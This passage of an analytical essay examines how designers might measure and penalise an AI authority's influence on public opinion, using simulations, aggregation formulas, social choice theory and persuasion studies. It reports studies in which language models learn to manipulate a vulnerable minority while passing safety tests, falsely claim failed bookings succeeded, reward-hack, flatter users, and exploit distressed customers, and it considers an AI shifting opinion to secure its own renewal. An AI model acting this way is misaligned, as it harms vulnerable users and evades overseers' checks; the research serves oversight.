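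This casts doubt on a well-known earlier result. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The political content of the feeds changed substantially and people used the platforms less, but their attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. The study only switched algorithms off, so if Meta's algorithms affect people as X's does, it could have found no effect even if they had changed opinions years before. Or Meta's algorithms may never have had much political effect, since its platforms differ from X in content and ownership.

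The argument from X also has a gap. The experiment didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for anyone, so the contrast is between two groups of people, one of which had actively chosen a chronological feed. That group was somewhat older and better educated. The contrast remained after adjusting for such differences, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, might contribute to it.

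A penalty based on switching off the authority's influence would rest on the wrong comparison. It would compare a country after eight years of influence with the same country after two further months of silence, while the designers want to compare it with a country that never had the influence. If the authority has gained ten points of support and one of them fades during the silence, the test would measure an induced shift of one point.

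How much of the effect fades may depend on how long the influence lasted. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, simulated an online discussion of abortion among 200 artificial people, most of them in favour, and added 80 AI agents who argued against it. Withdrawing the agents after 10 of the 50 rounds left opposition only 1 point higher than without them. Withdrawing them at round 30 left it 5.5 points higher, about the same as keeping them throughout. The artificial people were language models, and the sizes are not stable, since the paper's main comparison gives 12.5 points on the same topic for agents who stayed throughout. Still, the pattern fits the results from X.

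Neither switch on X measurably changed which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards each party. Seven weeks is a short time to change such stable attitudes. Each participant also switched while nearly everyone else on X carried on as before, so the experiment measured local effects.

A more thorough interruption might reveal more. Gauthier and colleagues mention a 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook altogether and became less polarised, presumably because they also lost the accounts they followed. The equivalent for the weapons authority would be to suspend its inspections as well as its announcements. That would be dangerous, and if somebody used the suspension to carry out an attack, opinion would shift for a reason unrelated to the influence under study.

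### Simulated societies

If no real society is a suitable stand-in, the designers can try to simulate one. They give each of many language-model agents a description of a person, connect the agents in a network, let them exchange messages, and record the beliefs they end up expressing. They run the simulation once with the authority and once without it.

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) simulates a society with agents drawn from 10,000 profiles based on a worldwide survey of values. In each round, some of the best-connected agents tried to influence their contacts' views on a statement such as "AI automation will lead to mass unemployment". Using a large language model for every conversation would have been impractical, so a small network trained to imitate one handled most of them. Across five runs with different random seeds,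 the shares of agents who agreed or disagreed varied by at most 0.01 per cent.

That shows the simulation is repeatable, not that it is accurate. Independent random choices average out across a billion agents, but a mistaken assumption about how people react does not. When Guan and colleagues had agents discuss short videos, the agents changed their stance in 30% of conversations in Chinese and 25% in French. In another test, half the influential agents rejected the statement about unemployment and half were neutral. The population drifted towards neutrality rather than disagreement, and Guan and colleagues infer that it was inclined to believe the statement from the start. Agents built from a language model may bring that model's leanings with them, and a penalty would count those leanings as part of what citizens would have thought without the authority. Guan and colleagues describe their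 results as hypotheses to test, not evidence about real societies.

Other checks also compare one model with another. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) compares the tone of its simulated posts with real data, but it compares how opinions change with a classical equation of the kind in the previous section. On nuclear energy, the language models' opinions shifted abruptly where the equation predicted gradual change. The comparison doesn't show which is closer to how people's opinions change.

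#### Comparisons with real changes of mind

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) directly compared people with language models simulating them. In the study, 391 British people gave their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. They read three Reddit comments on each topic and gave their views again. Six language models then simulated each participant, using a prompt that included the participant's age, education, personality and initial view.

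When given people's true initial views, five of the six models showed no systematic bias. Their answers were still off by 0.64 to 0.90 points from the typical person's final view, on a five-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Their answers changed more often than people's did, but by less, and their ranking of how convincing the comments were had almost no relation to the human ranking.

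When the models had to guess the initial views from the rest of the description, all six failed on both the initial and the final views. This is a serious problem for a comparison society. The designers could survey citizens just before the authority takes office and start the simulation from their true opinions, but for as long as the authority lasts, each later round would start from opinions that the simulation produced in the round before. Pohl and colleagues call the likely result "simulation drift". They tested only one step, so how fast it grows is unknown.

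Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, looked at several steps in a row. They recruited 2,832 Americans, put them in groups of four, and gave each group one of 107 disputed topics. Over about half an hour, each person wrote short posts and chatted with the three others in turn. After removing groups with incomplete or off-topic answers, the researchers had 697 left. Language models then played the same people, starting from their real initial opinions. Chuang and colleagues measured how far each group converged by the change in the standard deviation of its private opinions, on a six-point scale:

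| Group members | Change in spread of private opinions |
|---|---|
| People | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), a small open language model | −0.34 |
| The same model after training on the human discussions | −0.06 |

The untrained agents' opinions converged more than three times as much as the people's did, apparently because the agents gave in too easily to whomever they were talking to. Additional training mostly fixed this and also helped on topics it hadn't covered, but the agents still made errors in predicting how individuals changed their minds. Errors were also larger when the agents responded to one another's messages than when they saw what the humans had actually written, and a simulated society consists entirely of agents responding to one another.

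Agents who give in too easily would distort a penalty in two ways. First, a comparison society in which everyone soon agrees would make the real country look divided, and the authority might be penalized for disagreements it didn't cause. Second, these agents put too little weight on their own innate opinions. In the previous section's simple model, the global effect is the local effect divided by that weight, so a simulation that used a weight of 0.1 when the true weight was 0.3 would overstate the spread of influence threefold.

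#### Individuals and averages

Making simulated individuals more accurate doesn't necessarily make a simulation of society more accurate. Suppose one simulator is wrong about each of 1,000 citizens by around ten points, in random directions, while another is wrong about each by only three points but always too high. The second is much more accurate about individuals, but its estimate of the average is off by three points, while the first's is off by only about 0.3 because its errors mostly cancel.

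Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested this with small statistical models that imitate groups of language-model agents. Giving these models the opinions of an agent's neighbours improved predictions of the agent's next opinion in all 16 settings, but improved forecasts for the whole group in only some of them. Guan and colleagues found something similar in their imitation network. On one topic, two versions from the same training run were almost equally accurate about single conversations, but misjudged how often people change their minds by 7.1 and 2.5 percentage points. Both studies measured accuracy against language models rather than people, so they show that the problem can occur but not how large it would be in a real country.

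The designers therefore have to test averages directly, and the results so far are mixed. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites work in which simulations predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did, and other work in which simulated samples varied too little. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared nine systems' estimates of Kamala Harris's favourability among voters in 2024 with five good polls. All nine estimates were too high, typically about 60%, which was some 10 to 15 points above the polls, and internet access didn't reliably help. The systems date from 2024 and the researchers asked them plain questions without trying to improve their answers, so newer or better-prompted systems may do better. But the researchers could detect these errors only because they had polls of the actual society, and no such polls exist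 for a society without the AI.

#### Whose news would the agents read?

Even with better language models, a ten-year simulation would need news, because citizens react to recessions, wars and scandals. The designers could use real news from the country with the authority, but the authority will have caused some of the events reported. For example, a party may have risen by promising to abolish it. If the simulated citizens read this news, the authority will influence the comparison society too. Otherwise, someone has to invent ten years of alternative news.

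The language models have the same problem, because those trained after the authority was founded will have learned from text by people it influenced. Models trained before then avoid this, but their picture of how people talk and what they care about will gradually become outdated.

### Does a society have a natural course?

Even with unlimited computing power, designers would have to choose which society to simulate, because "the same country without the authority's influence" could mean several different societies. Suppose that 60% of citizens support unannounced inspections, and that the designers have somehow learned the other figures in this invented table.

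| Comparison society | Support for inspections | Induced shift |
|---|---|---|
| The country has no ban and no authority | 45% | 15 points |
| A human agency enforces the same ban | 54% | 6 points |
| The AI authority enforces the ban but makes no announcements | 58% | 2 points |

The shift is 15, 6 or 2 points, and no measurement can settle which figure is right, because each answers a different question.

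The word "natural" fits a society even less well than it fits a feed of random items. Schools, churches, newspapers and political parties shape opinion in every country, usually on purpose, and social media feeds shape it too. Gauthier and colleagues mention research that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the platform introduced it in 2016. A forecast based on a country's past data includes any such influence in its baseline. Gauthier and colleagues' chronological feed isn't neutral either, because it favours whoever posts most often.

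A causal effect can be measured against any definite alternative, whether or not it is a natural course, just as a drug trial can compare a new drug with an old one. But a penalty also discourages every departure from the baseline, so someone has to justify protecting that baseline. If the biotechnology industry campaigns against inspections unopposed in the country without an authority, a penalty that holds opinion to that course protects the industry's influence.

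The human agency is probably the easiest of the three to defend. If both institutions enforce the ban equally well, the approval from preventing attacks appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the authority isn't penalized for keeping the peace. Researchers can also study how the public sees real inspectorates. The drawback is that the baseline then includes whatever influence on public opinion a government press office normally gets away with.

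Even after the designers choose an alternative, society could still develop in more than one way under it. In Kuran's model of public support, a small difference in what people expect of one another can decide whether an opposition stays silent or wins mass support. Suppose that without the authority, support for inspections would have been either 30% or 70%, with equal probability. If the penalty is measured from the average, 50%, an authority that had no influence would be penalised for a 20-point shift in either case. If the designers instead penalised only support below 30% or above 70%, an authority that tipped the country from 30% to 70% would face no penalty.

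## How should shifts in different groups be combined?

Suppose the designers of the weapons authority have agreed on a comparison society and somehow know what every citizen would have thought in it. They must then combine millions of individual shifts into a single penalty. Any formula for doing this will give some very different outcomes the same penalty, so the designers have to choose which differences to ignore.

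### Three summaries of the same change

Let opinions run from −1 (abolish the authority) to 1 (keep it permanently). For each of N citizens, write xᵢ for her opinion in the comparison society and yᵢ for her opinion in the actual one. The simplest summary is the change in average opinion:

M = (1/N) × sum of (yᵢ − xᵢ)

In M, one person's move up cancels another's move down. The average size of individual changes ignores direction, so nothing cancels:

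A = (1/N) × sum of |yᵢ − xᵢ|

The designers could also compare the two opinion distributions, which record how many people hold each position but not who they are. A common measure for this is the Wasserstein distance. Imagine each distribution as a row of sand heaps, where a bigger heap means that more people hold that position. The Wasserstein distance is the least distance, on average, that the sand has to travel to turn one row into the other. To calculate it, sort the opinions in each society from lowest to highest and compare those with the same rank:

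W = (1/N) × sum of |y₍ᵢ₎ − x₍ᵢ₎|

where x₍ᵢ₎ and y₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th lowest opinions in the two societies. For example, suppose three citizens would have held 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 without the authority, and with it they hold 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The average person moved by 0.23, but W is only 0.03, because two of them simply swapped places.

W is never larger than A, since leaving each person's sand on her own path is one way to do the job and W uses the cheapest way. It is also never smaller than the change in the average, ignoring the sign. Here is how the three summaries handle some invented cases:

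| Case | M | A | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and everyone switches to the opposite view | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone starts at 0; half move to −0.4 and half to 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 11 of 1,000 voters move from −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.00022 | 0.00022 | 0.00022 |
| 400 of 1,000 voters, already in favour, move from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The switch to opposite views comes from *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Pagan and Lanzetti, 2024). The average person has moved halfway along the scale, yet a pollster would see no change. The paper's real example is the American presidential elections of 1960 and 1964. The Democrats won both, but western states such as California moved to them while southern states such as Alabama moved to the Republicans. The example is loose, since the Democrats' share of the national vote rose from about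 50% to 61%, but a national total would still hide the southern shift.

When two halves of the country move apart, the average does not change, but A and W both reflect the shift. Neither distinguishes polarisation from convergence, since all three figures would be the same if the two halves had started at −0.4 and 0.4 and met in the middle. Designers who object specifically to polarisation would have to measure the spread of opinion separately.

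The eleven voters are the most awkward case. If everyone above zero votes to renew the authority, their shift turns a defeat by 490 to 510 into a victory by 501 to 499. This shift measures 0.00022 under all three summaries. The figure is more than 500 times as large when 400 existing supporters become more enthusiastic, although nobody's vote changes.

### What the designers could estimate

M and W can be calculated from anonymous totals for each society, but calculating A requires the same person's opinion in both. Nobody lives in both, so even perfect surveys of the two societies would only give limits for A. If opinion were spread evenly from −1 to 1 in each society, A could be anything from 0 (nobody changed) to 1 (everyone switched sides).

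To narrow this down, the designers would need a model that predicts individuals, like the one Carroll and colleagues had for recommender users. But errors that cancel out in M add up in A. Suppose the authority has influenced nobody, but the model places half the citizens 0.2 too high and the other half 0.2 too low. M will still be correct, but A will be 0.2.

A compromise is to calculate W separately for each group and average the results:

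group distance = sum over groups of (group's share of the population × W within the group)

The result always lies between W and A. Suppose that without the authority the north would be at 0.5 and the south at −0.5, and that under the authority they trade places. W for the whole country is 0, but the distance within each region is 1. Dividing people by year of birth would probably miss this, so the designers need some idea of which groupings would reveal a shift. They should also use characteristics that the authority can't change. If they group people by party, a citizen whom the authority persuades to switch parties will also switch groups.

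### When individuals change and the distribution doesn't

The paper that Pagan and Lanzetti summarise, *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023), examines whether a recommender could produce a hidden shift of this kind. Its users don't influence one another. Each item is a point on the same scale as opinions, and a user's opinion changes at every step:

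new opinion = α × initial opinion + β × current opinion + (1 − α − β) × item shown

Users respond better to items closer to their own opinion. The recommender observes only these responses. It shows each user the item she has responded to best so far, except that every T steps it tries a random one.

If the recommender never tries a second item, each user sees her first random item for ever. Her opinion settles at

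h × initial opinion + (1 − h) × item, where h = α / (1 − β)

The number h measures how strongly she holds to her initial opinion, from 0, where she adopts the item's position, to 1, where she ends with the opinion she started with. Lanzetti and colleagues derive formulas for the case in which initial opinions and items follow the same bell curve. These formulas give the figures below, in units of the curve's standard deviation. The figures in both columns are square roots of average squared distances, so large moves count for more than they do in A and W.

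| Hold of initial opinion (h) | Typical individual change | Distance between distributions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.13 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

With h = 0, the recommender has replaced everyone's opinion with a random one, but the bell curve looks exactly as it did before. The rows for 0.2 and 0.8 have identical final distributions, although people moved four times as far in one as in the other, so the designers could not tell which had happened by surveying the final distribution.

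This divergence occurs only if initial opinions have little influence, the recommender rarely shows anything new, and the items are spread in much the same way as people's opinions. If the recommender shows a new random item at every step, the items average out and people drift towards the middle. With α = 0 and β = 0.8, the spread of opinion falls to a third of its original size, which a survey would easily detect. If the items are spread differently from people's opinions, the whole distribution moves towards the items.

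Simulations with less extreme settings gave similar results. When α was zero, the settings with the largest individual changes tended to have the smallest changes in the distribution. This pattern was weaker when α was 0.1 and absent by 0.2. Lanzetti and colleagues scaled each set of results by its own maximum, so these comparisons are of relative sizes. Pagan and Lanzetti acknowledge that both halves of the model are simplified and that they had little real data to test it against.

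An authority seeking support would presumably send messages that favour it, which would move the average. The model is therefore more relevant to a system that tells different people different things, as a chatbot easily can.

### Influence on a few people

Suppose an authority shifts the preferences of 2% of citizens by 0.5 and leaves everyone else's alone. The average size of the shift across all citizens is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, the same as if it had shifted every citizen's preferences by 0.01, but most people would regard these as different acts.

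The concentrated shift is also hard to find. If researchers survey 1,000 people in each society and opinions have a standard deviation of 0.5, the change in the average is uncertain by about 0.04 either way, so the surveys couldn't detect a shift of 0.01. Among the twenty or so people affected, the uncertainty is about 0.3, so a shift of 0.5 would be detectable, but only if the researchers knew which twenty to compare.

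Squaring the shifts before averaging makes a concentrated shift count for more. By that measure, moving 2% of citizens by 0.5 is fifty times worse than moving everyone by 0.01. Squaring doesn't help with the eleven voters, because each of them hardly moved.

#### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how ordinary training could lead to concentrated influence. Carroll had also led the work on the preference-shift penalty. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that was almost entirely well-behaved at first because of its safety training. They then repeatedly trained it on ratings of its replies from other language models, which played its users.

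In one setting, users told the chatbot about problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Most users rated sound advice highly, but a susceptible minority preferred encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while continuing to give everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the descriptions didn't say these users were gullible. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored the same as before training.

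The obvious remedies only partly worked. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour. In another setting, where a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter out harmful conversations, the first model stopped lying but began talking users out of the trip.

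In another setting, involving politics, the model learned to agree strongly with each user's views, however extreme. If such agreement made real people's opinions more extreme, people on the left and right would move in opposite directions, and M might stay near zero.

The researchers decided in advance how the susceptible users would respond. The experiment therefore shows that training can find such people if they exist, but not how many there are. It also used a model that is now very old.

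#### What researchers have found since

Companies have since tried training on real users' approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), by researchers at Meta, describes training chatbots to earn "Love" reactions. A model of these reactions predicted which chatbots would get more positive feedback, but optimising for the reactions also led to reward hacking, where a system raises its score in ways its designers didn't intend.

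In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to this behaviour. The update had looked good on aggregate measures in a small user trial, though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. This supports the worry about ratings and averages, but OpenAI did not report that the model singled out susceptible people.

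Real conversations show how uneven the risk can be. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the harms they studied, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. This rate rose with signs that the user was vulnerable.

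Users also gave these conversations more thumbs-up ratings than usual, so training on ratings could make the problem worse. But Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, mostly measured the potential for harm, because it's rarely possible to tell from a transcript what a person really values or does next.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares how language models judge someone's actions as outside evaluators with what they tell that person directly. When talking to the person, the models left out between 27.7% (Claude) and 46.3% (Llama) of their criticisms. Emotionally vulnerable users were less likely to get honest feedback.

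Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test of selective treatment in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. They gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant, with a hidden instruction to promote an option the model would not otherwise recommend. In one case, an airline customer with very little money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without the instruction, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. With it, the model cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

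Jiang and colleagues sent matched messages that differed in one sentence, such as whether money was tight or not an issue, and calculated

targeting = increase in exploitation for the vulnerable customer − increase for the matched customer

where each increase is the effect of adding the hidden instruction. Fourteen models promoted the option, and twelve exploited distress or money worries. Among the nine open models, money worries raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more than the matched message did. The two newest OpenAI models in the test showed no such targeting, so the behaviour is avoidable.

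These models were following an instruction, whereas Williams and colleagues' model had learned from ratings. Jiang and colleagues also measured what the assistants wrote, not what customers did. Together, the newer studies suggest that selective treatment is a real problem in some current systems, but none shows that training on real users' ratings teaches a model to single out susceptible users.

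### Who should count for more?

Suppose the designers have estimated the average size of the shift in each group, S. They can combine these estimates with weights that add up to 1:

penalty = λ × sum over groups of (group's weight × S)

Alternatively, they can set a limit that S may not exceed in any group. The table shows the results of three schemes for invented shifts, assuming that none of the eleven voters is in the vulnerable group.

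| Shift | Equal weight per person | Vulnerable 2% count tenfold | Limit of 0.05 for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vulnerable 2% move by 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.085 | Exceeded |
| Everyone moves by 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.040 | Not exceeded |
| Eleven voters in 1,000 cross the midpoint | 0.00022 | 0.00019 | Not exceeded |

**Equal weight per person** follows the principle behind one person, one vote. Nobody has to decide which citizens need special protection, which leaves less room for political bargaining. The objection is that an authority could change a small minority's opinions drastically while incurring almost no penalty.

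**Extra weight for vulnerable people** addresses that objection, and the chatbot studies give some reason to think that AI systems may treat such people worse. But somebody has to identify them, and intuition is unreliable. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the open models were more exploitative toward customers who claimed to know the subject well than toward those who said they didn't understand it. A register of vulnerable citizens would also be useful to a manipulator. Another objection, this one of principle, is that a higher weight treats a distressed person's change of mind as more suspect than anyone else's, even if she changed it because of good evidence.

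**Extra weight for pivotal voters** addresses the authority's motive directly, because these are the people whose opinions affect renewal. In a legislature of 101 equal districts with 1,000 voters each, eleven people in one district could decide who has the majority. But pivotal voters aren't a fixed group. In the vote of 490 to 510, any eleven of the 510 opponents could have reversed the result, and different people may be near the midpoint at the next election. For the penalty on the eleven voters' shift to equal the penalty for moving everyone by 0.01, each of them would also have to count about 90 times as much as anyone else. Because the weights add up to 1 and each of the eleven moved by 0.02, no weight could make the penalty larger than the one for moving everyone by 0.02.

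The designers could instead penalise the change in the probability of renewal:

probability of renewal in the actual society − probability of renewal in the comparison society

This measure would account for the eleven voters if anyone could estimate it precisely enough. In a contest that close, an error of two percentage points in forecasting the comparison society could change the predicted result from certain defeat to certain victory. The measure would also leave out a rise in support from 70% to 95% in a country where renewal was never in doubt, though such a rise might leave no effective opposition for later votes.

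**A limit for each group** prevents the authority from offsetting a large shift in one group with restraint elsewhere. It works well for the vulnerable 2%, provided they form one of the groups. But ten yes-or-no characteristics divide a population into 1,024 groups, and a survey of 10,000 people would include only about ten from each. If the designers test 100 groups separately, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they should expect about five to appear to exceed the limit by chance when the authority has done nothing. A looser limit avoids these false alarms but allows more influence in every group. A separate group for the eleven voters would not help, because each moved by only 0.02, well within the limit.

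A reasonable compromise would give people equal weight and add limits on the shifts in a few large groups named in advance. It would still miss a small push on wavering supporters. Testing the authority's behaviour may be an easier way to detect that, for instance by sending it pairs of enquiries, one from a firm supporter and one from a wavering one, and comparing the replies.

The authority shouldn't set the weights or define the groups. A legislature could, but parties have their own interests. For example, a party that depends on the authority's popularity would want low weights for the groups the authority is winning over. The legislature should at least fix the weights and groups before the results come in, so that a majority can't excuse a shift after learning whom it helped.

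### Which results of social choice theory apply?

Social choice theory studies rules for turning many people's preferences into a collective decision. Its most famous result is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951, which concerns rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. Arrow proved that if a rule works for every possible set of rankings, it can't meet all of these conditions:

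- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

The theorem doesn't rule out adding up shifts, because the sum uses measured distances and not rankings.

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains even with numerical utilities if neither the zero point nor the unit can be compared between people. Shifts escape this result too, since zero means "no change" for everybody. But the units still matter when shifts are added. Suppose one policy shifts group A by 0.3 and group B by 0.1, and another shifts A by 0.1 and B by 0.4. The first has the smaller total, 0.4 against 0.5. If a survey had used a scale that doubled A's figures, the totals would be 0.7 and 0.6, and the order would reverse. Multiplying the shifts would avoid this reversal,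 but a policy that left one group unchanged would then score zero however much it shifted the others.

John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 would support a weighted sum of shifts only if each person's loss of utility were proportional to her shift, and even then it would not supply the weights. Under the theorem, if individuals and society both rank risky prospects by expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. But a shift is not itself a loss of utility, and a citizen may be glad that she changed her mind.

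Other results apply to votes about the penalty. For a vote between two options, such as a direct vote on whether to renew the authority, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that treats voters equally, treats the options equally and lets one changed vote break a tie. A country that wants those properties has to accept that a few voters will sometimes decide the outcome.

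Arrow's theorem does apply if legislators rank several weighting schemes and want a collective ranking. Suppose three equally large parties have these preferences:

| Party | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Equal weights | Extra weight for the vulnerable | Group limits |
| Blue | Extra weight for the vulnerable | Group limits | Equal weights |
| Green | Group limits | Equal weights | Extra weight for the vulnerable |

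Two of the three parties prefer equal weights to extra weight for the vulnerable, two prefer extra weight to group limits, and two prefer group limits to equal weights. If they vote on two options at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the result. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite also proved in the 1970s that any voting rule with three or more possible winners sometimes rewards people for misstating their preferences, unless it relies on chance or gives one voter all the power.

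Legislators can avoid both problems if they vote on one number at a time, such as how many times a vulnerable person should count. If each legislator has a favourite value and likes others less the further they are from it, no other value can beat the median favourite in a majority vote. If the rule is to adopt the median, no legislator gains by misreporting her favourite. A legislator who wants a vulnerable person to count 3 times when the median is 5 can't lower the median by asking for 1, because 3 is already below it.

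## Over how many years should influence be counted?

The summaries in the previous section compare opinion in two societies on the same date, so the designers must also choose that date. Experiments offer little guidance because they are short. Carroll and colleagues' simulated users made ten choices each, the experiment on X's feed lasted seven weeks, and many persuasion studies consist of a few minutes of reading or conversation followed by a questionnaire. A weapons authority might operate for forty years, and most of the voters who saw its founding would be dead by then.

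A message that moves opinion by ten points for an afternoon may make no difference to a renewal vote three years later. A much weaker message could change the result if its effect never fades, or if the authority repeats it every month.

### What remains of a conversation

Two December 2025 papers, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*, report how far AI chatbots shifted political opinions, with follow-up measurements about a month later.

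*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 8.6 and 11.8 points towards the model's side, compared with a control group. A month after the first experiment, 36% of GPT-4o's effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, put the figure higher, at around half, in an AFP story carried by Vanguard.

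For the *Nature* paper, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 American election. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that after about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections produced shifts of roughly 10 points, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Facts seem to account for much of the effect. In Canada, the share of people who said they would vote for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points after a conversation with the chatbot that promoted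 him, but by only about 2.5 points when the chatbot was told to avoid facts and evidence.

Lin and colleagues contacted the Americans again more than a month later and estimated that 34% of the change in candidate preference remained. About 16% of participants didn't return. If all of them had gone back to their original views, the figure would be 25%.

Both figures come from comparing each person's change at the follow-up with their change just after the conversation, regardless of what caused either change. A more direct test compares the two randomly assigned groups at the follow-up. In that comparison, 26% of the original effect remained, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. One third is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much remained in the United States, though it is less certain than the British estimate.

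Newer models have a larger immediate effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 between October 2025 and May 2026, in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. On average, they moved people 13.9 points further than a chat about a non-political subject did. Among the 2,782 participants who gave their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), or about 14% of its original size. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

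In a separate experiment, a conversation with AI raised donations to a children's charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus. Four and a half months later, the researchers offered the participants another £1 and could no longer detect an effect.

These experiments mostly measured how an argument affects people who pay attention to it. The participants in the *Nature* experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real politics. An authority that had to wait for citizens to start a conversation would reach fewer of them, but it could try again every month for decades.

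### Adding up repeated pushes

Suppose the authority raises its average approval by one point every month. If a conversation moves a person by 12.9 points, one citizen in thirteen would need to have such a conversation each month. Let r be the share of the accumulated shift that survives from one month to the next. Then

new shift = r × old shift + 1

The shift stops growing when the amount that fades each month equals the amount the authority adds:

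x = r × x + 1, so x = 1 / (1 − r)

The shift settles at 2 points when r = 0.5 and at 10 points when r = 0.9. The same monthly push can therefore be a nuisance or a serious threat, depending on how fast people return to their old opinions.

| Share surviving each month (r) | Shift after three pushes | Long-run shift | Long-run shift if 60% approved at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.56 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
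| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 10 | 8.2 |
| 0.95 | 2.85 | 20 | 13.6 |
| 0.99 | 2.97 | 100 | 28.8 |

The long-run shift is most sensitive to r when r is high. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the shift from 10 points to 20, while raising r from 0.5 to 0.55 adds only 0.2 points. But after three months, the shifts for 0.9 and 0.95 differ by only 0.14 points. If individual opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment would need about 250,000 people in each of two groups to measure a shift to within 0.14 points. Designers therefore couldn't use a pilot study of ordinary size to predict whether the long-run shift would be 10 points or 20.

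The 100 points in the last row are impossible. If 60% of citizens approved of the authority at the start, it can gain at most 40 points. The formula goes wrong because it assumes each push has the same effect however many people already approve. The final column assumes instead that each push wins over one-fortieth of those who still disapprove, which is one point at first and less later. The long-run shift is then 1 / (1 − r + r/40). The two versions nearly agree at r = 0.5 and differ by about a fifth at 0.9. At 0.99, the simple formula gives 100 points and the other gives about 29.

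#### Does influence fade at a constant rate?

The formula also assumes that the same share of an effect survives every month, which the experiments give some reason to doubt. If 42% survived each month, only about 0.02% would be left after ten months. But in the 2026 follow-up, mostly about ten months after the conversations, 14% was left, which would require a monthly r of about 0.82. The long-run shift is 1.7 points with an r of 0.42 and 5.6 points with an r of 0.82.

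The experiments used different models and issues, so their effects may have faded at different rates. But a single effect can also fade quickly at first and slowly afterwards. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which a persuasive effect fell by about half in ten days and then stayed at that level for up to a month.

Slow fading later could matter more than the rapid loss at the start. Suppose 90% of each push disappears within weeks but 10% is permanent. A one-point monthly push then adds a lasting 0.1 points a month, or 12 points in ten years and 36 in thirty, if nothing else limits it. The 2026 follow-up can't show whether the remaining 14% was permanent or still fading, and the confidence interval for that share runs from about 3% to 26%. If that share were permanent, thirty years of one-point monthly pushes would add between 11 and 92 points,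 and the upper figure is again impossible.

#### Does the second push work as well as the first?

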